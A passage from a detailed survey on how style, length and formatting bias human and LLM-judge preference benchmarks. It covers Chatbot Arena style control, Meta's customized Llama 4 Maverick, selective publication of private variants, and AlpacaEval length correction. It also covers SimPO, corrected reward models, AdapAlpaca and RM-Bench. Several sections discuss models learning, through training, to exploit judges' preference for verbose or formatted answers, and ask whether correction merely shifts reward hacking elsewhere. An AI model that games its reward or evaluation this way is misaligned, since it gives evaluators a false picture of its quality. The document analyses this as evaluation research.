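These changes fit the common impression that small models had learned to present their answers well, but they don't prove that the correction is the right size. Claude 3 Opus moves up two, eight or six places depending on which features are in the regression, and the votes alone can't show which version is closest to the truth.

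### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 and reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, according to the text reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Meta had tuned this version for the kind of judgment Arena collects. It ranked second, and according to The Decoder it dropped to fifth with style control turned on.

The experimental version was not the model Meta released. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson called it a chat-optimized version and said the company experiments with many custom variants. In an example of its style from Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data, the model was asked what time it was and replied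 with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never answered the question.

LMArena then added the released model, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post placing it 32nd. Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, while the released version was 30 places lower.

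Style that the regression missed may not explain the whole remaining difference. The two versions may also have differed in the content of their answers, and ranks exaggerate small gaps in score where many models are close together. Still, correcting for length and formatting left the customized model far above the one that developers could download. Its appeal to voters also lasted beyond the launch. A plain Bradley-Terry fit to votes from April to July 2025, in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, still places it among the top ten models.

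### Adding more features

About two weeks after the launch, on 22 April 2025 according to its blog index, LMArena published an extended correction. It had noticed that newer models wrote in a more emotional tone, so it added the number of emojis and a sentiment label to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the labels by classifying the tone of the chatbot's replies in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

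Positive sentiment had a strong positive coefficient, even when the regression left out the formatting features, while neutral and negative tones had a penalty. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With all the features included, Grok 3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Before April 2025, a developer could therefore have gained votes through tone, and style control would not have corrected for it.

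Adding features such as tone to the regression can also remove credit for real quality. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to insult them. An insulting answer to "Roast me" does what the user asked, and a regression that treats its tone as style removes credit for that. Arena repeated the caveat that its analysis was observational and that positive sentiment might go along with better answers.

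Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard with nearly the same regression, which controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Its users preferred slower answers, possibly because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that versions with extended thinking do better than ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Thinking delays an answer and may also improve it, so controlling for loading time probably removes some of the benefit of thinking. Scale AI warns that unobserved confounders may explain the effects of its style features.

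### The default ranking and the missing trials

In its 2024 post, LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting, which could show voters the same content at different lengths or with different formatting. There is no sign that the operators have published such a trial. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists no style experiment, though it might not include research projects.

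Readers still had to turn on style control themselves when Llama 4 came out in April 2025. It had probably become the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes on search answers differently. An entry from LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* describes the text ranking of 28 October 2026 as "style control, default view".

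The default seems to control for the original four features. The votes LMArena released in July 2025 came with token and formatting counts for style control, but no sentiment labels or emoji counts. The operators had said in April that they would soon add sentiment control to every leaderboard category, but the changelog doesn't list this change.

Arena added two other terms in May 2026, when it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for style, because a model doesn't control which side its answer appears on, so the correction takes away no credit for quality. The case for the company term is less clear. LMArena had found in 2025 that Gemini models did better when the preceding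 context came from other Gemini models, which might reflect a real ability to continue in a familiar manner.

### Private variants and selection

Developers can also use the votes to decide which model to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles and found that some companies had tested many anonymous versions on the site and published only the best version's score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4. Meta had 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

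Choosing the best of N noisy scores biases the result upward even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues write this as E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]. To test it on Chatbot Arena itself, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

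LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. The confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is within statistical noise. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It added that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants.

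LMArena is right about the noise. An interval of ±20 points implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average, and new votes would gradually correct this. But a company's variants are not identical. If one wins because it is longer, warmer or more heavily formatted, new votes will not remove that advantage from its score, because new voters will keep preferring it for the same reason.

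LMArena's view is that this kind of selection helps developers find the models people like. In an introduction to the company, it called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models optimize for the preferences of millions of people. This position is reasonable if LMArena only claims that the leaderboard measures preference. It is harder to reconcile with style control, which is meant to separate the substance of an answer from the appeal of its presentation.

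LMArena changed its rules somewhat after the dispute. Its September policy (LMArena, 2025) lets every developer test multiple variants and treats the score of a model first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every variant's score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, but the policy requires neither. Willison criticized the operators' first reply for not addressing this point, since developers can still test many models and quietly withdraw the ones they don't choose.

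### Arena votes as a yardstick

Researchers also use Arena's votes to validate other evaluations. Dubois and colleagues cited a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ranking as support for length-controlled AlpacaEval. WildBench, which gives its model judge checklists, was validated by its agreement with Arena. Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% for Arena-Hard. If the votes reward style, close agreement with them can't show that an evaluation is free of style confounds.

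An incomplete correction can even agree with voters better than a complete one. Suppose a model judge scores an answer of quality Q and length s as Q + 0.5s, while Arena's voters behave as if they scored it Q + 0.25s. Subtracting 0.25s from the judge's score would match the voters perfectly but leave half of the judge's length bias in place. Subtracting the full 0.5s would remove the bias but match the voters less well. The improvement in AlpacaEval's correlation therefore suggests that the correction brought GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length closer to the voters' preference. It can't show that the correction removed the preference entirely, or that removing it entirely would be correct.

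It is hard to measure how much the votes depend on style. Liu (2026) analyzed 98,000 of the votes that LMArena released in 2025, using 11 simple features of length, formatting and tone. A regression using only these features ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among models with nearly equal overall win rates, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on the models' win rates. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides close contests goes too far, because two models with equal win rates can still give answers of very different quality to the same question, and the better answer may also be longer or more clearly organized.

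Surge AI took a more direct approach, rechecking 500 votes and disagreeing with 52% of them. It takes this as evidence that voters reward confident presentation over accuracy. But Surge AI sells the expert judgments that would replace such votes, and disagreement alone doesn't show which side was right. Wu and Aji's experiment is better evidence because they knew in advance which answers contained errors.

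Evaluators could instead compare their results with Arena's style-controlled ranking, but that ranking comes from the same kind of observational regression. If the AlpacaEval and Arena adjustments both remove credit for useful detail along with credit for padding, the corrected rankings may agree because they share the same error.

Developers may also be able to raise their models' agreement with Arena's preferences without much broader improvement. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fixed-size fine-tuning set from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and a model judge, so the gain might not carry over to live human votes. This is a better defense of Arena's ranking than of Arena-Hard, whose correlation with that ranking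 evidently did not prevent a large gain with little improvement elsewhere.

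## What happens when models are optimized for a regression-corrected score

A developer can raise a corrected score in four ways: rewording the prompt, limiting the length of answers at generation, publishing the best of several variants, or training the model. Only training changes the model itself, though publishing the best variant changes which model the evaluator sees. Most of the evidence on these four methods is about AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, and very little of it comes from experiments that varied only the correction.

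### Prompts and word limits

Dubois and colleagues found that asking for more or less detail could still move some models' corrected win rates by about 12 points. The size of the remaining shift also depends on the judge. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with eight open reward models in place of GPT-4 Turbo. A reward model learns from human preferences to give each answer a single score, usually for use in training. After Huang and colleagues applied AlpacaEval's regression to these scores, the relative spread across the concise, standard and verbose prompts was 9.5% for the steadiest reward model, close to the 10% for GPT-4 Turbo, but 18.3% for Eurus-RM-7B. An evaluator who changes the judge therefore can't assume the correction will work as well.

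A word limit controls length more precisely than a request for detail, if the model follows it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, reports that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded its limit on 49% of instructions. The researchers therefore trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on preference pairs whose prompts stated a limit and in which an answer over the limit lost. The trained model exceeded its limit 3% of the time.

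They then added word limits to the AlpacaEval instructions and scaled all the limits by a common factor. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from about 23% to 29%, depending on the factor. With no limit it scored 26.5%, so the best factor raised its score by about 2.5 points, to the level of Mistral Medium, a commercial model.

The researchers present this range as evidence that developers can still manipulate the corrected win rate. Some of it may be noise, since a win rate near 26% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, and the range runs from the lowest of several results to the highest. Tight length limits also force a model to leave out useful information, which ought to lose it some comparisons. Choosing the length of answers seems to be worth a few points, which can reorder models with similar scores but won't make a weak model look strong.

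### Choosing among variants

There is less evidence on selection. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports corrected win rates from 71.0% to 72.4% for versions of one model trained at different learning rates. Other settings matter more. Changing the target margin, for example, raised the corrected win rate of a version of Mistral 7B from 16.8% to 21.5%. Its raw win rate also rose, from 14.3% to 20.8%, so the gain didn't come from exploiting the correction.

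A developer who picks the highest-scoring of several variants also gains from luck. If ten variants are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. On AlpacaEval, all variants answer the same 805 instructions, so their errors are more alike and the gain from luck is smaller. But the gain also lasts longer, because the instructions never change, whereas new votes on Arena gradually correct a lucky score.

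A length correction doesn't correct for luck or for selection for other features of style. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick kept most of its lead on Arena after style control, but Meta had both tuned and selected that version, so we can't isolate the effect of selection from this case.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) saved 18 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages) from each training run. They selected the two best from each run by their scores on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose questions have known answers, and measured corrected win rates only for those two. The corrected score therefore played no part in the selection. In their most successful run, the best checkpoint gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard and the average checkpoint gained 2.93, so the choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice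 of learning rate.

### A suspicious score for a verbose model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 20 ways, combining four datasets with five training objectives, and one result looked wrong to them. A model trained simply to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised its length-controlled win rate by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain of the 20, but its best checkpoint gained only 2.45 points on MixEval-Hard. Its answers also grew by 1,883 characters on average, which roughly doubled their length. Another model gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard and 5.08 points on the length-controlled win rate.

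D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect a failure of positivity, since the model may rarely have written an answer as short as the baseline's. They point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

The shape of AlpacaEval's length term, which levels off for large differences, makes such a failure more likely. Suppose all of a model's answers are between 1.5 and 4.5 standard deviations longer than the baseline's, and it wins 60% of comparisons. The tanh in the length term then varies only from about 0.91 to 1. Two very different fits describe these data almost equally well:

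| Model term | Length coefficient | Predicted win rate at the observed lengths | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.36 | 0.80 | 59–61% | 41% |
| 0.41 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

A sample of 805 judgments is too small to distinguish a constant 60% win rate from one that drifts between 59% and 61%. Dubois and colleagues penalized large length coefficients to deter truncation, and this penalty pulls the estimate towards the fit with the smaller length coefficient. A model that never writes briefly may therefore keep much of the advantage that the correction was supposed to remove.

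It's uncertain whether this happened to the imitation-trained model, because positivity depends on how many short answers the model wrote, which can't be determined from an average length. The score also looks less strange next to results on a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, where the model's best checkpoint gained 5.05 points and the best of all 20 models gained 5.95.

Other models in the experiment grew far more verbose without scoring well. One added 12,669 characters per answer and lost 22 points on the corrected win rate, and another added 6,108 and lost half a point. A third is arguably odder than the one D'Oosterlinck and colleagues singled out, because its corrected win rate rose by 1.87 points even though its answers grew by 10,001 characters and its best checkpoint lost 6.5 points on the earlier version of MixEval-Hard.

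The high score may also have a cause unrelated to length. The model learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's judge. If the judge favors answers that resemble its own, imitation would raise the score at any length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting models for shorter or longer answers when positivity fails. Doing so here would supply the missing observations and help separate these explanations.

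### An 8B model ahead of a 70B model

SimPO, the method that gives Meng and colleagues' paper its title, is a form of preference optimization. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the model itself and scored them with a reward model called PairRM. The best and worst answers became a training pair. Training then minimizes

−log σ[(β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ],

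where y_w and y_l are the winning and losing answers to prompt x, π is the probability the model gives an answer, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. The constant β sets the scale, and γ is the target margin.

SimPO divides by length because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Without this division, the model would have to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the longer answer won. When Meng and colleagues removed it, a Mistral 7B model produced long, repetitive text and its corrected win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. SimPO therefore limits one route to verbosity during training, but it never trains on AlpacaEval's corrected score, so any pressure on that score is indirect.

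The SimPO version of the 8B model beat Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is from the same family and has almost nine times as many parameters, on AlpacaEval. But it lost to the 70B model on Arena-Hard, which has 500 mostly technical questions, and on WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users. WildBench's mixed reward averages comparisons with three baseline models and runs from −100 to 100, while its separate score grades each answer alone.

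| Measure | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With SimPO | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 26.0 | 44.7 | 34.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 25.3 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 22.3 | 33.8 | 41.1 |
| WildBench, mixed reward | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| WildBench, score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 |

The SimPO model already leads by 7.3 points on the raw win rate, so the length correction did not create this reversal, though it widens the lead to 10.3 points. The two models' answers have similar average lengths, 1,825 characters for SimPO and 1,919 for the 70B model, so the extra three points probably come more from the length coefficient estimated separately for each model than from the difference in length. A DPO-trained version of the 8B model wrote answers of almost the same average length as SimPO's (1,837 characters), but the correction raised its win rate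 by 2.4 points, compared with 4.2 for SimPO.

Unmeasured style could explain some of the lead. Training on pairs chosen by PairRM teaches a model to produce whatever PairRM scores highly, which may include a tone or layout that GPT-4 Turbo also rewards. A length correction doesn't remove the reward for such features. Researchers have shown that answers with no content can score highly after length correction. But GPT-4 Turbo also judges Arena-Hard, where the 70B model is ahead. If the SimPO model had mainly learned the style this judge favors, it should have led on both benchmarks. This doesn't rule out the style explanation, since style may count for less on Arena-Hard's technical questions, where one answer is often plainly wrong.

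WildBench attributes the SimPO model's ten-point lead over the 70B model on AlpacaEval to both that benchmark's mostly simple tasks and the way it prompts its judge. On WildBench, the SimPO model did about as well as the 70B model on information-seeking and creative tasks but worse on the rest. A benchmark made up mostly of tasks where a small model can keep up will overstate that model's overall ability. But equal performance on those tasks would produce a tie on AlpacaEval, not a ten-point lead, so task selection can't be the whole explanation.

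The training also seems to have really improved the model, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. SimPO raised the 8B model's score in every task category on WildBench. It closed about 60% of the gap to the 70B model on Arena-Hard and 80% of the gap on WildBench's mixed reward. But all these benchmarks used versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the gains may not carry over to newer judges. In *LSC-DPO*, the gains of models from an earlier study did not carry over to newer judges.

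The results suggest that the 8B model did improve on simple requests, but that AlpacaEval exaggerated the improvement. Task selection looks like the largest cause of the exaggeration, and style is plausibly the second largest. The correction accounts for about three points of the lead.

### Human votes on a small fine-tuned model

Meng and colleagues also applied SimPO to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, using a stronger reward model to choose the training pairs. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, 17 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, it rose from 36th place to 25th and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, as of September 2024.

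The human votes therefore also show that fine-tuning made the model more appealing, but they don't support ranking it above the best proprietary models of the time. It ranked about level with Gemma-2-27B-it, a model three times its size. Here too, the correction didn't cause the exaggeration. The SimPO model's lead over GPT-4 Turbo was even larger on the raw win rate, 65.9% to 46.1%, and the correction reduced it by only about two points. Arena's voters also reward style, so even the rise of 11 places may partly reflect presentation.

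Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* reports that the model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 40.8% to 59.1%. Its accuracy barely changed on GSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems (87.4% to 88.0%), and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (72.7% to 72.2%). GSM and MMLU don't measure how well a model explains or advises, so its answers to ordinary requests may still have improved. But the scores suggest that SimPO changed how the model answered much more than it changed its knowledge.

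The card also shows that the correction widens the gap between two models with nearly equal raw scores. Training the same Gemma model with DPO gave a raw win rate of 65.4%, half a point below SimPO's. The DPO version wrote 2,016 characters per answer and the SimPO version 1,833, and after correction SimPO led by 4.6 points. The wider gap is justified if the extra 183 characters were padding, but the scores alone can't show whether they were.

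### Training on a corrected reward

None of these models trained on a corrected score. Huang and colleagues did test that, by correcting the reward itself before training. They treat the reward a reward model gives to answer x as

r(x) = r*(x) + b(|x|),

where r* is the reward the answer deserves and b is a bonus that depends only on its length in characters. To estimate b, they fit a smooth curve of reward against length by a series of local regressions, in which answers of similar length count most. They then subtract the curve's value from each answer's reward. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this doesn't require knowing which model wrote an answer or which instruction it responds to.

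Suppose 2,000-character answers receive an average reward of 1.6, and 1,000-character answers receive 1.0. Before the correction, a long answer with a reward of 2.0 beats a short one with 1.7. Subtracting the average for each length leaves the long answer with 0.4 and the short one with 0.7, so the short one becomes the preferred answer in the training pair.

This correction is right only if deserved reward is unrelated to length, so that the whole slope is bias. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail for some sets of instructions, for example if every prompt asks for a concise answer. To address this, they multiply the curve by an adjustable constant before subtracting it, but choosing the constant requires knowing how quality varies with length.

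For the training experiment, Huang and colleagues used answers that Meng and colleagues had sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, five for each of about 60,000 prompts. They scored the answers with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, and trained both language models on these pairs with DPO. The table compares training on the original rewards with training on the corrected ones.

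| Starting model and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original (%) | Length-controlled win rate, corrected (%) | Average length, original | Average length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 51.4 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0 | 50.5 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 69.5 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

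Meng and colleagues measured average answer lengths of about 1,900 characters for Llama and 1,570 for Gemma before this training. The original rewards lengthened Llama's answers by more than a quarter, while the corrected rewards left their length almost unchanged. Gemma's answers grew by 34% to 51% with the original rewards and by about 14% with the corrected ones. Stronger corrections had a larger effect. For Llama with FsfairX, the corrected win rate rose and answers got shorter each time Huang and colleagues subtracted another fifth of the curve.

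Within each row, the runs differ only in how rewards were used to choose the training pairs, so this experiment isolates the effect of the correction, which few others do. It's strong evidence that a model trained on length-corrected rewards learns much less verbosity. The gain in win rate is harder to interpret because AlpacaEval's metric and the training reward both discount length, so a model trained on that reward will tend to do well on the metric. Raw win rates or human ratings would have been a more independent check, but Huang and colleagues report neither for the trained models.

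The paper also reports average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and instruction following, which is more independent evidence. DPO on the original FsfairX rewards lowered Gemma's average from 63.69% to 55.28%. The corrected rewards reduced such losses. A much cruder method, a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, also reduced them and raised the corrected win rate. Much of the benefit evidently comes from simply discouraging length, not from estimating its effect precisely.

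Huang and colleagues also tested the corrected rewards on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Across 33 reward models, the length correction raised the average score by 2.93 points. But the better answers on RewardBench tend to be shorter, which favors such a correction. Always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of the pairs right, and 90% in the hardest set of chat questions. The average gain was largest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which amounts to rewarding brevity. An improvement on this benchmark therefore can't confirm that the correction removed bias without affecting how the reward models score quality.

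The trained models may have drifted in other ways, such as in formatting or tone, which Huang and colleagues didn't measure after training. Their own tests give a reason to check formatting. Correcting the 33 reward models for headers, lists and bold type, but not for length, raised their RewardBench scores by 1.86 points on average, so many of them seem to reward heavy formatting as well as length. When both were corrected for, the gain was 2.58 points, less than from correcting for length alone, possibly because the two features overlap and the method doesn't account for that.

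The training also put fairly little optimization pressure on the corrected reward. All the sampled answers came from the models before training, and Huang and colleagues fitted the correction to those same answers. The models didn't go through several rounds of training, which could have reinforced any features the corrected reward still overrated. A harder test would keep sampling from the model as it trains, hold the correction fixed, and track formatting, tone and factual accuracy along with length. The evidence so far supports correcting rewards to limit verbosity, but we don't yet know whether doing so pushes reward hacking into other features of style.

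## Comparing answers matched on length and format

A length regression predicts how a judge would have voted if two answers had been equally long. An evaluator can instead show the judge answers that are about equally long or share the same formatting. The three ways to build such comparisons measure different things.

The easiest way to match answers is to filter existing ones and keep only the pairs of similar length. The length-balanced win rate doesn't do this. After filtering, length can hardly affect the verdict, but formatting, tone and content still differ within each pair. The filter also discards questions non-randomly. If only 64 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions have a pair of similar length, the win rate has a standard error of about six points and describes only those 64 instructions.

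An evaluator can match answers on length without dropping any instructions by changing the baseline. The tested model writes as it normally does, and the evaluator compares each of its answers with a baseline answer in the same length range. Formatting and tone can still differ. The quality of the baseline can also vary, because a model told to write 900 words may pad its answer.

The evaluator can also rewrite one answer in several styles, such as short, long and heavily formatted, while changing the content as little as possible. This tests the judge rather than the models that wrote the answers. Unlike a regression, it can separate the judge's bias toward a style from the credit an answer deserves.

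### AdapAlpaca: a baseline for each length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a matched-baseline version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca. They began with a theory of why judges prefer long answers. In their notation, the quality a judge sees in answer z to instruction x is

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x).

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

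To test how length affects judgments, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same instructions under different prompts. Biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic answers had about the same entropy as ordinary ones but lost most of their comparisons. Pasting an answer three times in a row made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Asking for detail raised both entropy and the win rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects judgments mainly through the information it carries.

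The pasting experiment is good evidence that this judge did not reward length alone. But entropy doesn't show whether a reader needs the information. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also had about the same entropy as ordinary answers, but they lost. The theory also weakens the case for matching on length, because if longer answers win by containing more information, matching can over-adjust too.

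Hu and colleagues created the baselines by asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer all 805 instructions five times, each time within a different 200-word range. A 150-word answer is compared with a baseline answer from the shortest range, and a 700-word answer with one from the range of 600 to 800 words. They also compared each set of baseline answers with AlpacaEval's usual baseline, whose answers average 364 words.

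| Length range (words) | Average length (words) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The same model wrote all five sets, but they are not equally strong. The raw win rate rises with length up to about 700 words and then drops, presumably because few of these simple instructions warrant a 900-word answer. A 50% win rate against the longest baseline is therefore probably easier to achieve than 50% against the second longest.

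Hu and colleagues also used the matched baselines to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. They compared the Tülu 2 models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after DPO training. DPO raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 against matched ones. The smallest model gained 4.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. About two-thirds to five-sixths of the improvement therefore remained after matching. These shares are approximate because DPO lengthened the average answer from about 190 words to about 275, which moved many answers into a range with a different baseline.

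### Human votes on matched answers

Hu and colleagues recruited 25 technology industry workers who know language models well, and assigned five to each comparison. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts. The "quality enhancement" prompt asks for a richly detailed, relevant and logical answer.

| Prompt | Humans, usual baseline | Judge, usual baseline | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
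|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled win rates with the human votes on the usual baseline, find gaps of up to 24 points, and conclude that the length correction is unreliable. This comparison is unfair because the human votes include any effect length had on the voters, which the length-controlled rate is supposed to exclude, so the two should differ. The human votes on matched answers are a better standard, and against them the gaps shrink to about 6, 2 and 10 points.

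Matching still works better, with the judge and the humans differing by about one point on matched answers and about four on unmatched ones. The results were similar for two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. But the judge and the humans may still share a style bias.

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points in the human votes and 50 points in the judge's. This judge was therefore no more sensitive to length than the humans were, which complicates the usual account of length bias. After matching, the concise answers still trailed the detailed ones by 26 points. This may be partly because a 200-word range is wide enough that a 50-word answer is still compared with baseline answers that average 146 words.

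### RM-Bench: right and wrong answers in three styles

In *RM-BENCH*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) use rewriting to test reward models. They collected prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For the 183 chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used known results or unit tests to find one right and one wrong. For safety, the correct answer either helps when refusal would be needless or refuses when help would be harmful, and the incorrect answer does the opposite.

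GPT-4o's original answers were mostly long and formatted in Markdown, the markup for headings, bullets and bold type. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, Markdown |
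|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

One chat prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct concise answer calls it a thought experiment illustrating quantum superposition, in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone observes it. The incorrect concise answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. Choosing between these two is a normal comparison because their styles match, and a reward model gets it right by preferring the correct answer. The comparison is hard when the correct answer is concise and the incorrect one has headings and bold type, because the style favors the wrong answer. It is easy when the styles are swapped.

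Liu and colleagues scored slightly different wordings of these answers with a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct sentence received 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66. The correct sentence would therefore win the normal comparison by only 0.01 and lose the hard one by 0.18.

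The next table gives accuracy over all four domains for some of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. All of them date from 2024 or earlier.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
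| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

Skywork had the highest average, but it did slightly worse than guessing in the hard cells. FsfairX, which Huang and colleagues used in their training experiment, got only 18.6% of the hard chat comparisons right. The Tülu model trained on Arena votes was barely better than chance at finding the correct answer when the styles matched, but it strongly preferred longer or more formatted answers. This fits the other evidence that Arena voters reward style.

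A reward model can score well on hard comparisons by favoring plainer answers rather than by ignoring style. A rule that always chose the plainer answer would get every hard comparison right, every easy one wrong and about half of the normal ones right. SOLAR seems to favor plainer answers, since it does better on hard comparisons than on easy ones. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of resistance to style. By that measure, SOLAR's bias is smaller than Skywork's and in the opposite direction.

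### From reward models to trained models

Language models trained against a reward model that is less influenced by style should also rely less on style. Liu and colleagues tested this with four Tülu 2.5 reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the four language models that other researchers had trained against them by reinforcement learning. For each language model, they calculated how much AlpacaEval's length correction raised its win rate relative to the raw figure. The increase was larger when the reward model more often scored a correct concise answer above an incorrect detailed one. Similarly, language models' Arena-Hard scores held up better under style control when their reward models were more accurate on hard chat comparisons.

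Four models are very few, and the second relationship depends heavily on one of them. Three of the reward models got 13% to 20% of the hard chat comparisons right, while the fourth got 53%. A large gain from the length correction also doesn't mean that a model is good. A model can get one by writing briefly, and the reward model with 53% was mediocre at telling right answers from wrong ones when styles matched (60%).

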